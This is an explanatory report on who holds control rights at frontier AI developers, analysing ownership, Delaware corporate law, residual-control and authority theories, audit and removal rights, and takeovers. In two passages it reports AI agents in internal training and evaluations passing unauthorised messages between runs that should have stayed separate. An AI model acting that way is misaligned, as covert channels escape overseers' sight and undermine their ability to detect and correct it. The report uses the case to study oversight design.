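# Control rights and accountability at frontier AI developers: who appoints, who removes, who audits and who can sell

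## The rights that make up ownership, and what accountability requires

Control rights are legal powers over what a company does, or over who decides what it does. In an ordinary company, most of them come with ownership. The owner appoints and dismisses the directors, looks into the company's affairs, takes the profits and may sell the stake. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have split these rights among foundations, trusts, founders, investors, employees and public officials. Whether such a company answers to anyone for harm to the public depends on which of these rights its overseers hold.

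Suppose a developer plans to release a new model next week, and a shareholder, trustee, outside auditor or state official thinks the model is dangerous. Which legal right would let that person stop the release?

Several familiar rights would not by themselves stop a dangerous release. A right to inspect the company might confirm the danger and give the overseer something to publish, but the release could still go ahead. Selling shares changes who owns them but doesn't stop the release. A right to appoint directors helps if the appointees form a majority of the board and come to share the overseer's view, since directors owe their duties to the company, not to whoever appointed them. A right to remove directors can be used against those who have already refused to stop the release, but their replacements must still meet and vote. Powers over the release itself are rarer. A majority of the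 board has one, as does anyone given a veto by the company's charter (its founding document), and a court or public authority may have one too. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Who Can Say No?* that outsiders at most AI laboratories can raise questions and publish warnings but cannot stop anything.

### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Lawyers have long treated ownership as a collection of separate rights and duties. The best-known inventory is in A. M. Honoré's essay "Ownership" (1961), which lists eleven "incidents", the features that together make up full ownership of a thing. Honoré had ordinary things in mind, such as land or an umbrella, and some of his incidents have only a rough counterpart in a company.

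| Honoré's incident | Meaning for an ordinary thing | Nearest counterpart for a shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Right to possess | Exclusive physical control | None: the company holds its own assets |
| Right to use | Personal enjoyment | None |
| Right to manage | Deciding who may use the thing, and how | Appointing and removing directors |
| Right to the income | Taking what the thing earns | Dividends, if the board declares them |
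| Right to the capital | Selling, giving away, consuming or destroying the thing | Selling or giving away shares; voting on a merger or dissolution |
| Right to security | Keeping the thing against forced transfer | Keeping the shares, unless a merger cashes them out |
| Transmissibility | Passing the thing to heirs | Bequeathing shares |
| Absence of term | Rights with no end date | Shares with no expiry |
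| Duty to prevent harm | Not using the thing to injure others | Laws that bind the company |
| Liability to execution | Losing the thing to creditors | Losing the shares to the shareholder's own creditors |
| Residuary character | Recovering full rights when a lease or similar interest ends | A share of what is left after the company pays its debts |

Appointing and removing both fall under Honoré's right to manage. He had no reason to separate them, because the owner of an ordinary object, such as a plough, has no board to elect. Selling falls under the right to the capital. Honoré lists no right of inspection, and someone who possesses and uses a thing doesn't need one. A shareholder neither possesses nor uses the company's assets, so they need a separate right to inspect. Courts recognised this right at common law before statutes such as Delaware's set its terms.

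Two of the eleven incidents are burdens on the owner, and both matter to people a company injures. The duty to prevent harm gives them grounds for complaint. Liability to execution, when it applies to the company's own property, lets people who have won damages collect them.

Economists work with shorter lists. Putterman (2014), in *Ownership and the nature of the firm*, counts three main components: the right to use an asset, the right to what it produces, and the right to dispose of it. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, defines a firm's owners as the people who hold both the right to control the firm and the right to take its net earnings. He means formal control, which for shareholders may amount to electing the board at intervals and voting on major transactions such as a merger. Under this definition, shareholders who never vote are still owners, but someone who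 controls the firm without any claim on its earnings is not.

A nonprofit has no owner, because no one holds both control and the right to residual earnings (what remains of income after all fixed claims). It may earn a surplus, but the law bars it from distributing that surplus to the people who control it, a rule Hansmann calls the nondistribution constraint. Hansmann argues that nonprofits exist because some customers and donors cannot tell whether they got what they paid for. For example, a donor who pays to feed famine victims in a distant country cannot check the delivery. Managers who may not keep the surplus have less reason to cheat, but their motive for working well has to come from pride, professionalism and identification with the organisation's goals.

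The same reasoning has some appeal for an AI developer, because directors with no share in the profits of a release have less reason to approve a dangerous one. But although the nondistribution constraint weakens a bad incentive, it gives nobody the power to dismiss directors who are careless or whom management has won over. It also does not stop a nonprofit from owning a business. A foundation can hold most of the shares in an ordinary company, as foundations in northern Europe commonly do. Hansmann observes that the company is then owned by a foundation that itself has no owner.

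His theory of who ought to own a firm leaves out the people of most concern here. He calls everyone who deals with a firm as supplier, lender, worker or customer a patron. Ownership, he argues, should go to the group of patrons *j* for which the sum

C°ⱼ + Σᵢ Cᶜᵢⱼ

is smallest. C°ⱼ is the cost of ownership when group *j* owns the firm, for example the cost of supervising managers and reaching collective decisions. Cᶜᵢⱼ is the cost to each group *i* of dealing with the firm by contract when *j* owns it. The sum runs over patrons only. A person who has never bought anything from an AI developer, and whom its model injures, appears nowhere in it. An arrangement can be efficient in Hansmann's sense and still leave strangers exposed.

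### What a shareholder in a Delaware company can do

The operating companies of OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's corporate statute sets the default rules unless a charter changes them.

Shareholders elect the directors, normally once a year. A company may have a staggered (or classified) board, divided into two or three classes whose terms end in different years. With three equal classes, an investor who wins every seat on the ballot at one annual meeting has a third of the board and must wait a year to win a majority.

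Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove directors before their terms end, with or without cause. If the board is staggered, they need cause by default, which in practice means some kind of misconduct. A director on such a board who votes in good faith for a release that shareholders think reckless is probably safe until the next election for that seat. Where a company uses cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on one candidate, a minority large enough to elect a director can block that director's removal without cause.

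Courts have stopped some boards from narrowing the right to remove directors. The directors of VAALCO, an energy company without a staggered board, announced that any attempt to remove them would be void because the charter and bylaws required cause. Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down that requirement in December 2015, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates for Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016). Directors also cannot dismiss one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* illustrates this rule with *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), in which the same court struck down a proposed bylaw to shrink the board.

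A shareholder's right to inspect company records is limited. The shareholder must make a written demand under oath for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a shareholder. Proper purposes include valuing the shares and investigating possible mismanagement, if the shareholder can offer some evidence for a credible suspicion. *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2025), signed on 25 March 2025, narrowed the right. The records now open to a shareholder include board minutes, materials given to the board for its decisions, directors' independence questionnaires and, according to Wolters Kluwer (2025), the last three years' annual financial statements. To get more, such as informal messages between directors, a shareholder must usually show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the documents are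 necessary and essential, according to Mondaq's guide to the amended law. Internal safety tests that never reached the board would probably fall into this harder category. Unless the company refuses outright, the shareholder must also wait five business days for a reply before suing, by which time a model due for release the following week may already be out.

Decisions that need a shareholder vote include changes to the charter, dissolution, the sale of substantially all the company's assets and most mergers. Product releases don't need one. The board normally has to approve a transaction before shareholders vote on it, so shareholders can reject what the directors propose but have little power to start anything themselves.

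Shareholders can also sue, either for a wrong done to themselves or on the company's behalf. In the second kind of case, called a derivative suit, they press the company's own claim against its directors, and any damages go to the company. Courts start from the business judgment presumption, that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. Shareholders can also sell their shares, although a company not listed on an exchange often restricts who may buy them.

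Shareholders cannot run the company. Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives the board authority over its business and affairs, and Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law. The board also ordinarily appoints and dismisses the chief executive. A majority shareholder who wants to halt a release must therefore persuade the directors or replace enough of them. The new board must then vote to halt the release, and management must comply. The directors may also lack the information to judge a release well. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a board that has seen only management's account of a model can approve its release without much legal risk.

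Section 141(a) does allow a company's charter to assign the board's powers to someone else. The charter could require a named trustee's consent before any model is released, so the trustee could block a release without having to remove anyone. OpenAI has an arrangement with a similar aim, in which a committee of its foundation's board can halt model releases.

### Legal forms that redistribute the rights

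A *share class* is a group of shares with identical rights under the charter. Delaware allows a charter to give one class the right to elect some of the directors, and to give those directors more than one vote each. Under the Delaware Code, only the class that elected a director can vote to remove that director without cause. Investors can therefore supply nearly all of a company's money and be unable to dismiss most of its board. Founders often get the same result with super-voting shares, whose voting power exceeds their economic stake. A class can also carry votes without a claim on profits. For example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors but holds no economic stake in the company.

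In a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit form, the directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in the charter. The form changes what directors must consider but not who elects them. It also gives the public no right to sue over how the directors balance these interests. In Delaware, only shareholders can bring that claim, and in an unlisted company they must together own at least 2% of the shares, which is a $10 billion stake if the company is worth $500 billion.

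A *nonprofit with a self-perpetuating board* has no shareholders, and its sitting directors choose their successors. Outside control rests largely with the state's attorney general, who can go to court when directors misuse charitable assets. A company with formal owners can work in much the same way. Policyholders formally own an American mutual life insurer, but Hansmann points out that they are too scattered to supervise anyone, and that most such companies have in effect been nonprofits with self-perpetuating boards.

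In a *purpose trust*, trustees hold property to advance a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take a careless trustee to court. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so the trust document or the law must appoint someone to enforce it. If the trust holds shares that elect directors, the trustees can discipline the board, but this leaves open who can discipline the trustees.

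### Information, explanation and consequence

A developer is accountable to an overseer when it must inform the overseer, explain its decisions and face consequences the overseer can impose. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, gives a similar definition that has become standard in academic work. All three elements are necessary, because an overseer without information will punish at random or not at all, and even full information is not enough if the overseer cannot act on it.

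Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a written record naming who approved a release provides what they call answerability, and that it becomes accountability only if the explanation can lead to correction, remediation, institutional change or a sanction. They also report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent access at the level of an employee. That access would give evaluators a great deal of information, but not the power to halt anything.

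Accountability requires information, explanation and consequences, and the rights of ownership provide these unevenly. Audit access provides information. Explanation requires an occasion when someone must answer questions, such as a board meeting, a regulator's hearing or testimony in a lawsuit. Removal, dismissal, damages and vetoes provide consequences. Appointment takes place before people have done anything in the role, so it can serve as a consequence only when a term ends and the appointer may decline to renew it.

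An arrangement can satisfy all three elements and still make a company accountable to the wrong people. Investors and the public agree about many risks, since a disaster would usually hurt the share price too. Their interests diverge when the potential harm exceeds the company's value, because limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested. For example, a hypothetical company worth $500 billion might consider a release that would add $10 billion to its value but carry a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so society as a whole would be worse off on average. But the shareholders' expected loss is only about $5 billion, even if courts make the company pay out everything it has, so a board perfectly accountable to them would go ahead with the release.

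People outside the company have few rights they can use to correct this. They have no vote, and the inspection statute does not cover them. They can sue for damages after harm occurs, if they can trace it to the company and the company can still pay. Otherwise they depend on legislators and public officials, or on someone inside the governance structure, such as a trustee, who has taken on a duty to protect their interests.

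### What the evidence can show

Economic and legal theory can show that one right is useless without another, such as a veto without access to test results, but not how much difference a right makes in practice. Governing documents specify who holds a power and what majority its use requires. Neither theory nor these documents can show whether the holder would use the power under pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it.

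Cases in which boards defied their investors are better evidence on that point, since they show which powers survived once people with money at stake fought back. But such cases are few, and they over-represent open conflict, because when a chief executive quietly drops a plan that the board could dismiss him for, there is no case to study. Court and enforcement records also over-represent disputes that nobody settled. They are the best source on who may sue and what a judge will order, but a poor one on whether the order made anyone safer.

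Statistical studies cover far more companies, but founders choose their companies' structures, and those who give shares to a foundation may differ from other founders in ways that also affect the results. Also, most of the recorded outcomes are financial. Survival is an especially doubtful measure of how well the form works because, as Hansmann warns, a nonprofit firm can last indefinitely while earning nothing on its capital.

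Experiments can provide better evidence of cause and effect because researchers can randomly assign who selects and pays an auditor. But the auditors in these experiments check things other than frontier AI models, so the findings apply to AI developers only to the extent that the incentives are similar. Audits of the developers themselves avoid this problem, but they show only what a company let outsiders see, usually on terms it had agreed to. They cannot show what the company withheld or what it would have done if the auditor could have blocked the release.

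## Theory: why the power to decide depends on information and removal

AI developers write safety policies to settle release decisions before they arise. A typical policy names dangerous capabilities, sets a level for each, and commits the company to safeguards once a model reaches that level. But nobody can list every danger in advance, so eventually a model will do something the policy doesn't cover. Economists have a theory about who will then decide what to do.

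### Residual control

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into two types. Specific rights are those written into the contract, and residual rights are all the others. Because listing every right over an asset in every possible future would cost too much, one party often does better to buy all the residual rights. Grossman and Hart define ownership as the purchase of these rights. Whoever holds them may decide anything that no contract or law has settled.

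Their simplest example is a publisher who pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book. The publisher then learns that another print run would be profitable, but the contract doesn't cover one. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print more.

Suppose a developer's policy covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, but tests before a release show that copies of the model pass messages to one another across runs that should have stayed separate. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe agents doing this in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations between May and July 2026. If the policy has no clause about such behaviour, whoever holds residual control makes the release decision. In a Delaware company that is normally the board, which may leave the decision to the chief executive.

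The wording of a safety body's powers therefore determines who decides cases that nobody foresaw. A committee that may block releases in five listed situations has five specific rights, and the board decides in every other situation. If every release needs the committee's consent, the committee also decides when an unforeseen danger arises. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an outside supervisor who could halt a short, published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level or letting autonomous agents operate outside an isolated test environment. They warn that a laboratory could draft the list so that it never applies. By Grossman and Hart's reasoning, the laboratory would still decide unforeseen cases even if the list were drafted in good faith.

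Audit access has the same weakness. Grossman and Hart mostly assume that owning a firm gives no extra information about it, because a customer could contract for the same audit of an independent supplier. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right, which seems likely at an AI developer. An auditor whose contract lists the tests to run and the documents to read must guess in advance where the problems are. If the contract lists only what the auditor may not see, the auditor can investigate unexpected results.

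In Grossman and Hart's formal model, two firms first make investments that are worth more inside their relationship than outside it. Later they make the decisions that their contract could not specify. By then both sides know the facts and can renegotiate at no cost, so they always reach the decision that maximises their joint gain, whoever owns the assets. Ownership affects how they divide the gain. For example, a printer with the right to refuse a second run can demand a better price for it. The share each side expects influences how much it invests beforehand.

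This reassuring result doesn't extend to people outside the contract. The people a release endangers take no part in the bargaining, and millions of strangers could hardly negotiate with a developer. Grossman and Hart note that when something blocks renegotiation, residual control affects how large the gains are as well as how they are divided. Who holds control may then determine whether a dangerous release happens.

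The drawback of giving control to a public overseer is that someone else must lose it. Grossman and Hart describe a manager who raises money from outside investors while keeping control of the project. The investors know the manager could divert the proceeds, so they may invest less unless they get some control too. Investors in an AI developer might react similarly to a trustee with the final say over releases, by paying less for their shares or demanding other protections. The theory includes no estimate of the size of this effect.

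Grossman and Hart compare their theory with the American insurance industry, where an important asset is the list of clients. They predict that agents will own the list when renewals depend heavily on the agents' own efforts. Agents who owned their lists generated about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where most policies are short-term, but only about 12% in life insurance. This pattern fits the prediction, but it is only a correlation, and it concerns how two businesses divide an asset, which is quite different from protecting third parties.

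### Control over assets and the people who use them

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat residual control over an asset as only the power to exclude other people from it. This power gives the owner some control over people, because the owner can dismiss workers individually. Workers who need the asset to be productive will act partly in the owner's interest, since they expect to bargain with the owner later. Someone who only buys a service from the firm can't dismiss a particular worker and can only stop dealing with the whole firm.

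Hart and Moore illustrate this with a chef on a yacht. The chef can learn, at a cost of 100, a cuisine worth 240 to one customer, a tycoon, and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later split the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal split gives the chef 80, so learning the cuisine isn't worthwhile. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the tycoon can replace the skipper, who then has no claim to a share. The chef gets half, or 120, and learns the cuisine.

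An AI developer's main assets are its computers and its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Staff have reason to anticipate the wishes of whoever can cut off their access to these. An outside evaluator working under contract has no such power. If it ends the contract, it loses its own access and the release still goes ahead.

An owner has less power over staff who can find similar assets to work with elsewhere. The chef has no other yacht to work on, but a senior AI researcher can probably join a rival with comparable computers. That option weakens the owner's threat to exclude the researcher and strengthens the researcher's threat to leave.

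Hart and Moore also separate control from profit, which Hansmann's definition of ownership combines. They argue that a firm can buy a share of another firm's profits by contract and needs ownership only to gain control. Their theory therefore gives no reason why an overseer must share in a developer's profits to control it.

Holmstrom (1999) objects in *The Firm As A Subeconomy* that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. This matters for AI developers because the company owns the models, and its shareholders or trustees can control those models only through a board and a chief executive.

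Authority delegated in this way is easy to take back. Schulze and Zellweger, in *Property Rights, Owner-Management, and Value Creation*, quote Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's remark that subordinates' authority in a firm is "loaned, and not owned". A chief executive who promises the safety team the last word on releases can break the promise when it becomes inconvenient. A board can abolish a committee it created by ordinary resolution. A committee established in the charter is safer because the directors cannot amend the charter alone.

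### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. Suppose a board must approve a release but knows only what the chief executive has told it. If the directors broadly trust the chief executive and can't tell a good proposal from a bad one, they will usually accept the recommendation, so the chief executive has real authority over the release even though the board has formal authority.

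Formal authority also affects who becomes informed. A director whose vote can stop a release has more reason to study the model than an adviser whom everyone can ignore. Aghion and Tirole also find that the amount of communication in an organisation depends on who holds formal authority. Staff may therefore report less to an overseer who gains a veto if they fear a refusal.

Aghion and Tirole argue that giving subordinates more real authority promotes initiative but reduces their superior's control. At an AI developer, the initiative worth protecting includes researchers looking for dangerous behaviour without being told to. Overseers who question every step might discourage this work as well as reckless releases.

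Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency, lenient rules and having several superiors among the conditions that increase subordinates' real authority. A committee that reviews a new model every few weeks has little time for each, and a rival's launch can make the decision urgent. When a foundation, a trust, investors and a regulator all oversee a company, each may leave the investigation to the others, and managers may be able to play one against another.

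Access to data doesn't guarantee real authority either, because someone still has to understand the data. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. For about two months, the company had evidence of the problem and the legal right to act on it.

### Separating those who propose from those who approve

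*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) studies organisations whose decision-makers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions. In a large company, the shareholders bear them. Fama and Jensen call shareholders residual claimants because they are entitled to the earnings left after everyone else has been paid. Managers may serve themselves at the shareholders' expense.

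Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps. Someone proposes it, someone approves it, someone carries it out, and someone monitors the results and rewards or penalises the people responsible. They call proposing and carrying out *decision management*, and approving and monitoring *decision control*. They hypothesise that organisations of this kind survive by giving management and control of the same decision to different people.

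At an AI developer, research and product teams might propose a release and engineers might deploy it, while a board or committee approves it and watches for incidents. These roles are no longer separate if the team that wants the release also decides whether the model has passed its safety tests. Accountants have long followed a similar rule. Fama and Jensen cite the advice that a person responsible for billing should have no role in receiving or recording customers' payments.

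All these organisations are headed by some form of board. In Fama and Jensen's account, the board can always appoint, dismiss and pay the top managers, and approve and monitor important decisions. They expect several senior managers to sit on a large company's board, so that it can hear what each thinks of the others' proposals and performance. They also expect that these managers can't be dismissed without the board's consent, since otherwise a chief executive could punish anyone who brought it bad news. An AI developer's head of safety would need the same protection to report problems to the board.

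Nonprofits have no shareholders, so no takeover or shareholder vote can remove their directors. Fama and Jensen argue that nonprofits compensate by choosing a different kind of director. Their boards generally have few or no voting insiders. Most directors are substantial donors who serve without pay, and existing members often approve new ones. The directors' continuing donations reassure other donors that they take the job seriously. Universities also appoint presidents and deans for fixed terms, so a formal review takes place even if nobody has complained.

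The one exception Fama and Jensen know of is the Roman Catholic Church, which relies on donations but has no board of major donors with real power over its decisions. They suggest that the clergy's vows, and training that is of little use outside the church, partly substitute for such a board by tying the clergy's interests to the church's survival.

These substitutes may not help a foundation whose wealth is a stake in an AI company. It doesn't depend on donations from its directors, so they don't have to prove their commitment by giving. If they also choose their own successors, no outsider can remove them, even though they haven't passed the test that Fama and Jensen thought made this tolerable. Such a foundation could more easily adopt fixed terms.

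Fama and Jensen argue that the organisational forms that survive are those that deliver what customers want at the lowest price while covering their costs. Like Hansmann's sum of costs, this test leaves out harm to people who have no dealings with the organisation, so a form's survival is weak evidence that it protects the public.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how information and removal depend on each other. A developer proposes to release a model that will earn 10. The model has a 0.4 probability of being risky, and a risky model has a 0.5 probability of causing harm of 30. A safe model causes no harm. The overseer weighs earnings and harm equally, no matter who receives the earnings or suffers the harm.

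Without an audit, the expected harm is 0.4 × 0.5 × 30 = 6. The release is worth 10 − 6 = 4 on average, so the overseer approves it.

An audit can reveal whether the model is risky. If it is, the expected harm rises to 0.5 × 30 = 15 and the release is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the overseer refuses it and the outcome is 0. If the model is safe, the overseer approves the release and the outcome is 10. The average outcome with an audit is therefore 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The audit adds 2 because it avoids a loss of 5 in 40% of cases.

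Now suppose the chief executive intends to ignore a refusal, so the overseer can enforce it only by dismissing the chief executive. Dismissal would cause a loss of 20, perhaps because staff would leave and projects would collapse. The overseer gives way, because the expected loss from doing so is only 5. The developer therefore releases the model whatever the audit finds, so the audit is worth nothing.

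The power to dismiss is equally useless without the audit, because an uninformed overseer would approve the release and never dismiss anyone, even if dismissal had no downside.

| Expected value of the overseer's decision | Enforcing a refusal costs 20 | Enforcing a refusal costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 4 | 4 |
| Audit | 4 | 6 |

The overseer's threat to dismiss the chief executive is credible only if dismissal costs the overseer less than 5. A chief executive who knows this will obey, so the overseer gets the full benefit of the audit without dismissing anyone. If dismissal costs more than 5, the chief executive can safely ignore the overseer. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that a regulator's warning has little force if its recipient knows that no order will follow.

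The usefulness of a removal right therefore depends on how much disruption using it would cause. A ready successor and staff who are willing to stay would both reduce that disruption. A formal right may do little by itself, as OpenAI's directors found after dismissing their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

A removal right can be valuable without an audit. If the probability of a risky model were 0.8, the expected harm would be 12. An overseer who could enforce a refusal would then stop the release without testing the model and avoid an expected loss of 2. A removal right alone is useless only when an overseer with no audit would favour release, which is probably the usual position at a company that exists to build and sell models. An audit can also be useful to someone without a removal right, if they can publish the findings and customers or courts then impose consequences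 on the company.

Real audits also make mistakes. Suppose the audit correctly identifies a risky model with probability *t* and wrongly condemns a safe one with probability *f*. Following its advice is then worth

0.4 × 5*t* − 0.6 × 10*f* = 2*t* − 6*f*.

With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the audit's value falls from 2 to 1.2. An audit that flags every risky model but also a third of safe ones has no value, so even an overseer with full power to enforce a refusal would do just as well ignoring it.

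Hart and Moore argue that one person should own both the hull and the galley of a yacht, because each is useless without the other. If two people owned them, anyone else working on the yacht would have to bargain with both owners and would gain less from improving the service. Audit access and the right to remove directors also depend on each other. If an evaluator can see the model but only a trust can remove the directors, the trust depends on the evaluator to report and the evaluator depends on the trust to act. Giving both rights to one body avoids this problem, but leaves nobody else well placed to notice that body's mistakes.

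### Whether the overseer cares about the harm

The example assumes an overseer who cares about all of the harm. An overseer who counts only half of it would put the expected harm from a model known to be risky at 7.5, less than the 10 the release would earn, and would approve the release despite having a perfect audit and the power to dismiss anyone who disobeyed. The overseer must count more than two-thirds of the harm for the audit to change the decision. An overseer who ignored the benefits would refuse any model that carried any risk, and the public would lose whatever good it might have done.

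The economic theories offer little guidance on how to find the right overseer. In Grossman and Hart's model, the contracting parties allocate control to suit themselves, while the boards that Fama and Jensen describe protect shareholders or donors. Neither theory explains who would choose an overseer for people outside these groups.

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it. They add that the person must have something to lose by failing to act. Detecting a problem requires the information that Aghion and Tirole connect with real authority, and stopping the system requires formal authority or an equivalent power. Challenging a decision gives someone who can't stop it a way to hold the decision-maker accountable.

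Whether a release is acceptable can depend on whether it can be reversed. In the invented example, suppose the developer could withdraw a harmful model quickly enough to limit the damage to 10 instead of 30. The expected harm from a known risky model would then be 5, and even an overseer who counted all of it would approve the release. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that an irreversible decision can be controlled only if someone can intervene beforehand.

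The requirement that overseers have something to lose gives them the right motive only if their losses rise with the public's. A supervisor whose savings are in the developer's shares, for example, has a lot to lose by refusing the developer, even when a refusal would protect the public.

Even an overseer with information and legal power may not act. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years. It used many of those powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Perhaps its officials thought they would lose too much by acting, like the overseer facing a loss of 20 from a dismissal. They may also have had too little to lose by waiting. The episode alone cannot show which explanation is right.

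To test whether a supervisor is independent, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". A supervisor whom the developer can dismiss has a reason to put the developer's losses ahead of the public's. Another body could hold the power of dismissal instead, but it would also need information and a reason to care. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the question of who guards the guardians has no final answer.

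## Theory: what the freedom to sell a stake does for accountability

An overseer who can block a developer's decisions may want to sell that power, and the buyer may care less about harm to the public. But if nobody can buy it, a careless or incompetent overseer may keep it indefinitely. Developers therefore have to decide which stakes in the company can be sold.

### Profits, votes and offices

A buyer might pay for a claim on a company's profits, a vote on its directors, or an office with the right to appoint them, such as a seat on a trust. An ordinary share combines the claim on profits with the vote, so an investor who sells it gives up both unless the charter has separated them.

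An office is harder to sell because its holder doesn't own it. In *Essex Universal v. Yates* (1962), a US federal appeals court accepted the rule that nobody may sell a corporate office by itself. But someone who sells enough shares to control a company may arrange for the buyer to take over the board at once.

A developer has good reasons to let people sell claims on its profits. Training models is expensive, and investors pay more for shares they can resell. Employees paid partly in shares eventually want cash. If the shares carry no votes, a sale can't change who decides about safeguards.

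Votes and offices are riskier to sell, because the highest bidder may expect to profit by changing how the company behaves. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has votes but no claim on profits, so the only reason to buy its shares would be control. The rules on transferring those shares therefore matter as much as the votes.

An overseer can also lose control without selling, if the company issues new shares to others. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, explains in Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* that a nonprofit with most of the shares in a single class would control the board "at least for a while". If it held 60 of 100 shares, it would lose its majority once the company issued 20 more to other people. Dorff thinks it would be safer to give the nonprofit its own class of shares with the right to elect most of the board.

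### The case for letting control change hands

The law professor Henry Manne made the classic case for takeovers in "Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control" (1965). When managers run a company badly, its share price falls below what it could be worth under better managers. An outsider can then buy enough shares to replace the board, improve the business and profit from the rise in price. For example, if a company that could be worth 100 trades at 70, a bidder who buys it for 80 and fixes it gains 20. Managers who fear such a bid have a reason to do their jobs well even if no bid comes. Manne thought this protected small shareholders, who would rarely organise to remove managers.

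Takeovers could discipline an AI developer that wastes money or whose recklessness would drive away customers or lead to lawsuits, because a careful buyer could profit by preventing those losses. But no buyer profits by preventing harm that the company would never have to pay for.

Manne also regarded the share price as the only objective measure of how well managers perform. If traders learn of a problem and sell, the price falls, and people who have never seen the company's records can tell that something may be wrong. But they can't tell what, because a dangerous model and disappointing sales could both lower the price. The price also reflects only losses that shareholders expect to bear.

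A company that isn't listed on an exchange has no daily price. Nolan (2025) reports that a funding round in October 2024 valued OpenAI at $157 billion and that the company was soon discussing another at up to $300 billion. By May 2026 its valuation was $852 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). These prices come from occasional negotiations with investors who have decided to buy, so they are a poor way to detect bad news. OpenAI's planned stock market listing would provide a better one.

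Selling a stake is a form of what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he contrasted it with voice, which means staying and trying to change things by complaining, voting or protesting. The threat of exit can make voice more effective, as when a large investor hints that it may not join the next funding round. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who might have complained loudest had switched, and the railways could cover the lost revenue with public money.

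A shareholder who sells because a developer seems reckless gives up their vote, probably to someone less worried. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, argue that if ethical investors sell, others will usually buy the shares for their higher yield and push the price back up. If the price does stay low, the shares end up with the investors who care least about the harm. Hart and Zingales would rather ethical investors kept their shares and pressed for change, but they accept that this works only if moral questions regularly come to a shareholder vote. Delaware companies don't normally put product releases to a shareholder vote.

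### How a takeover can remove safeguards

Hart and Zingales argue that takeovers can push a company towards profit even when most of its shareholders would rather protect the public, which they call "amoral drift". In their model, each shareholder puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on harm to other people, but only when they feel responsible for the decision that causes it. Shareholders will therefore pay full price for shares in a polluting company if somebody else decided to pollute.

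Suppose a company has 100 shares and is worth 100 with its safeguards and 120 without them. Dropping the safeguards would cost outsiders 50. If the shareholders vote on whether to drop them, each compares their part of the extra 20 in profit with the same fraction of the 50 in harm. They vote to keep the safeguards if

λ > (120 − 100) / 50 = 0.4.

Now a bidder who cares only about money offers 110 for the company, or 1.10 a share. The bidder will buy any shares offered, even if they total less than a majority. If the bid succeeds, the bidder will force out the remaining shareholders at 1.05 a share.

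Someone who holds one share knows that it almost certainly won't decide whether the bid succeeds. If the bid fails, a holder who sold got 1.10 for a share worth 1.00 and can buy it back. If the bid succeeds, a holder who sold got 1.10, while a share kept is worth 1.05. Selling is better either way, and the holder hardly feels responsible for what follows. So everyone sells, and the bidder drops the safeguards. The shareholders together gain 10 and the bidder gains 10, but outsiders lose 50, which leaves a net loss of 30.

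The shareholders might have refused this bid if they had voted on it together. They would have compared a gain of 10 with harm of 50, and anyone with λ above 0.2 would have voted against it. Shareholders who all have λ = 0.5 would vote the bid down by 100 shares to none, yet individually they would sell every share to the bidder.

No comparable bid would restore the safeguards, because the buyer would lose money. Shareholders won't sell for less than the 120 the company is worth without the safeguards, and restoring them would reduce its value to 100.

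| Gain or loss | Buyer pays 110 and drops the safeguards | Buyer pays 120 and restores them |
|---|---|---|
| Selling shareholders | +10 | 0 |
| Buyer | +10 | −20 |
| Outsiders | −50 | +50 |
| Everyone together | −30 | +30 |

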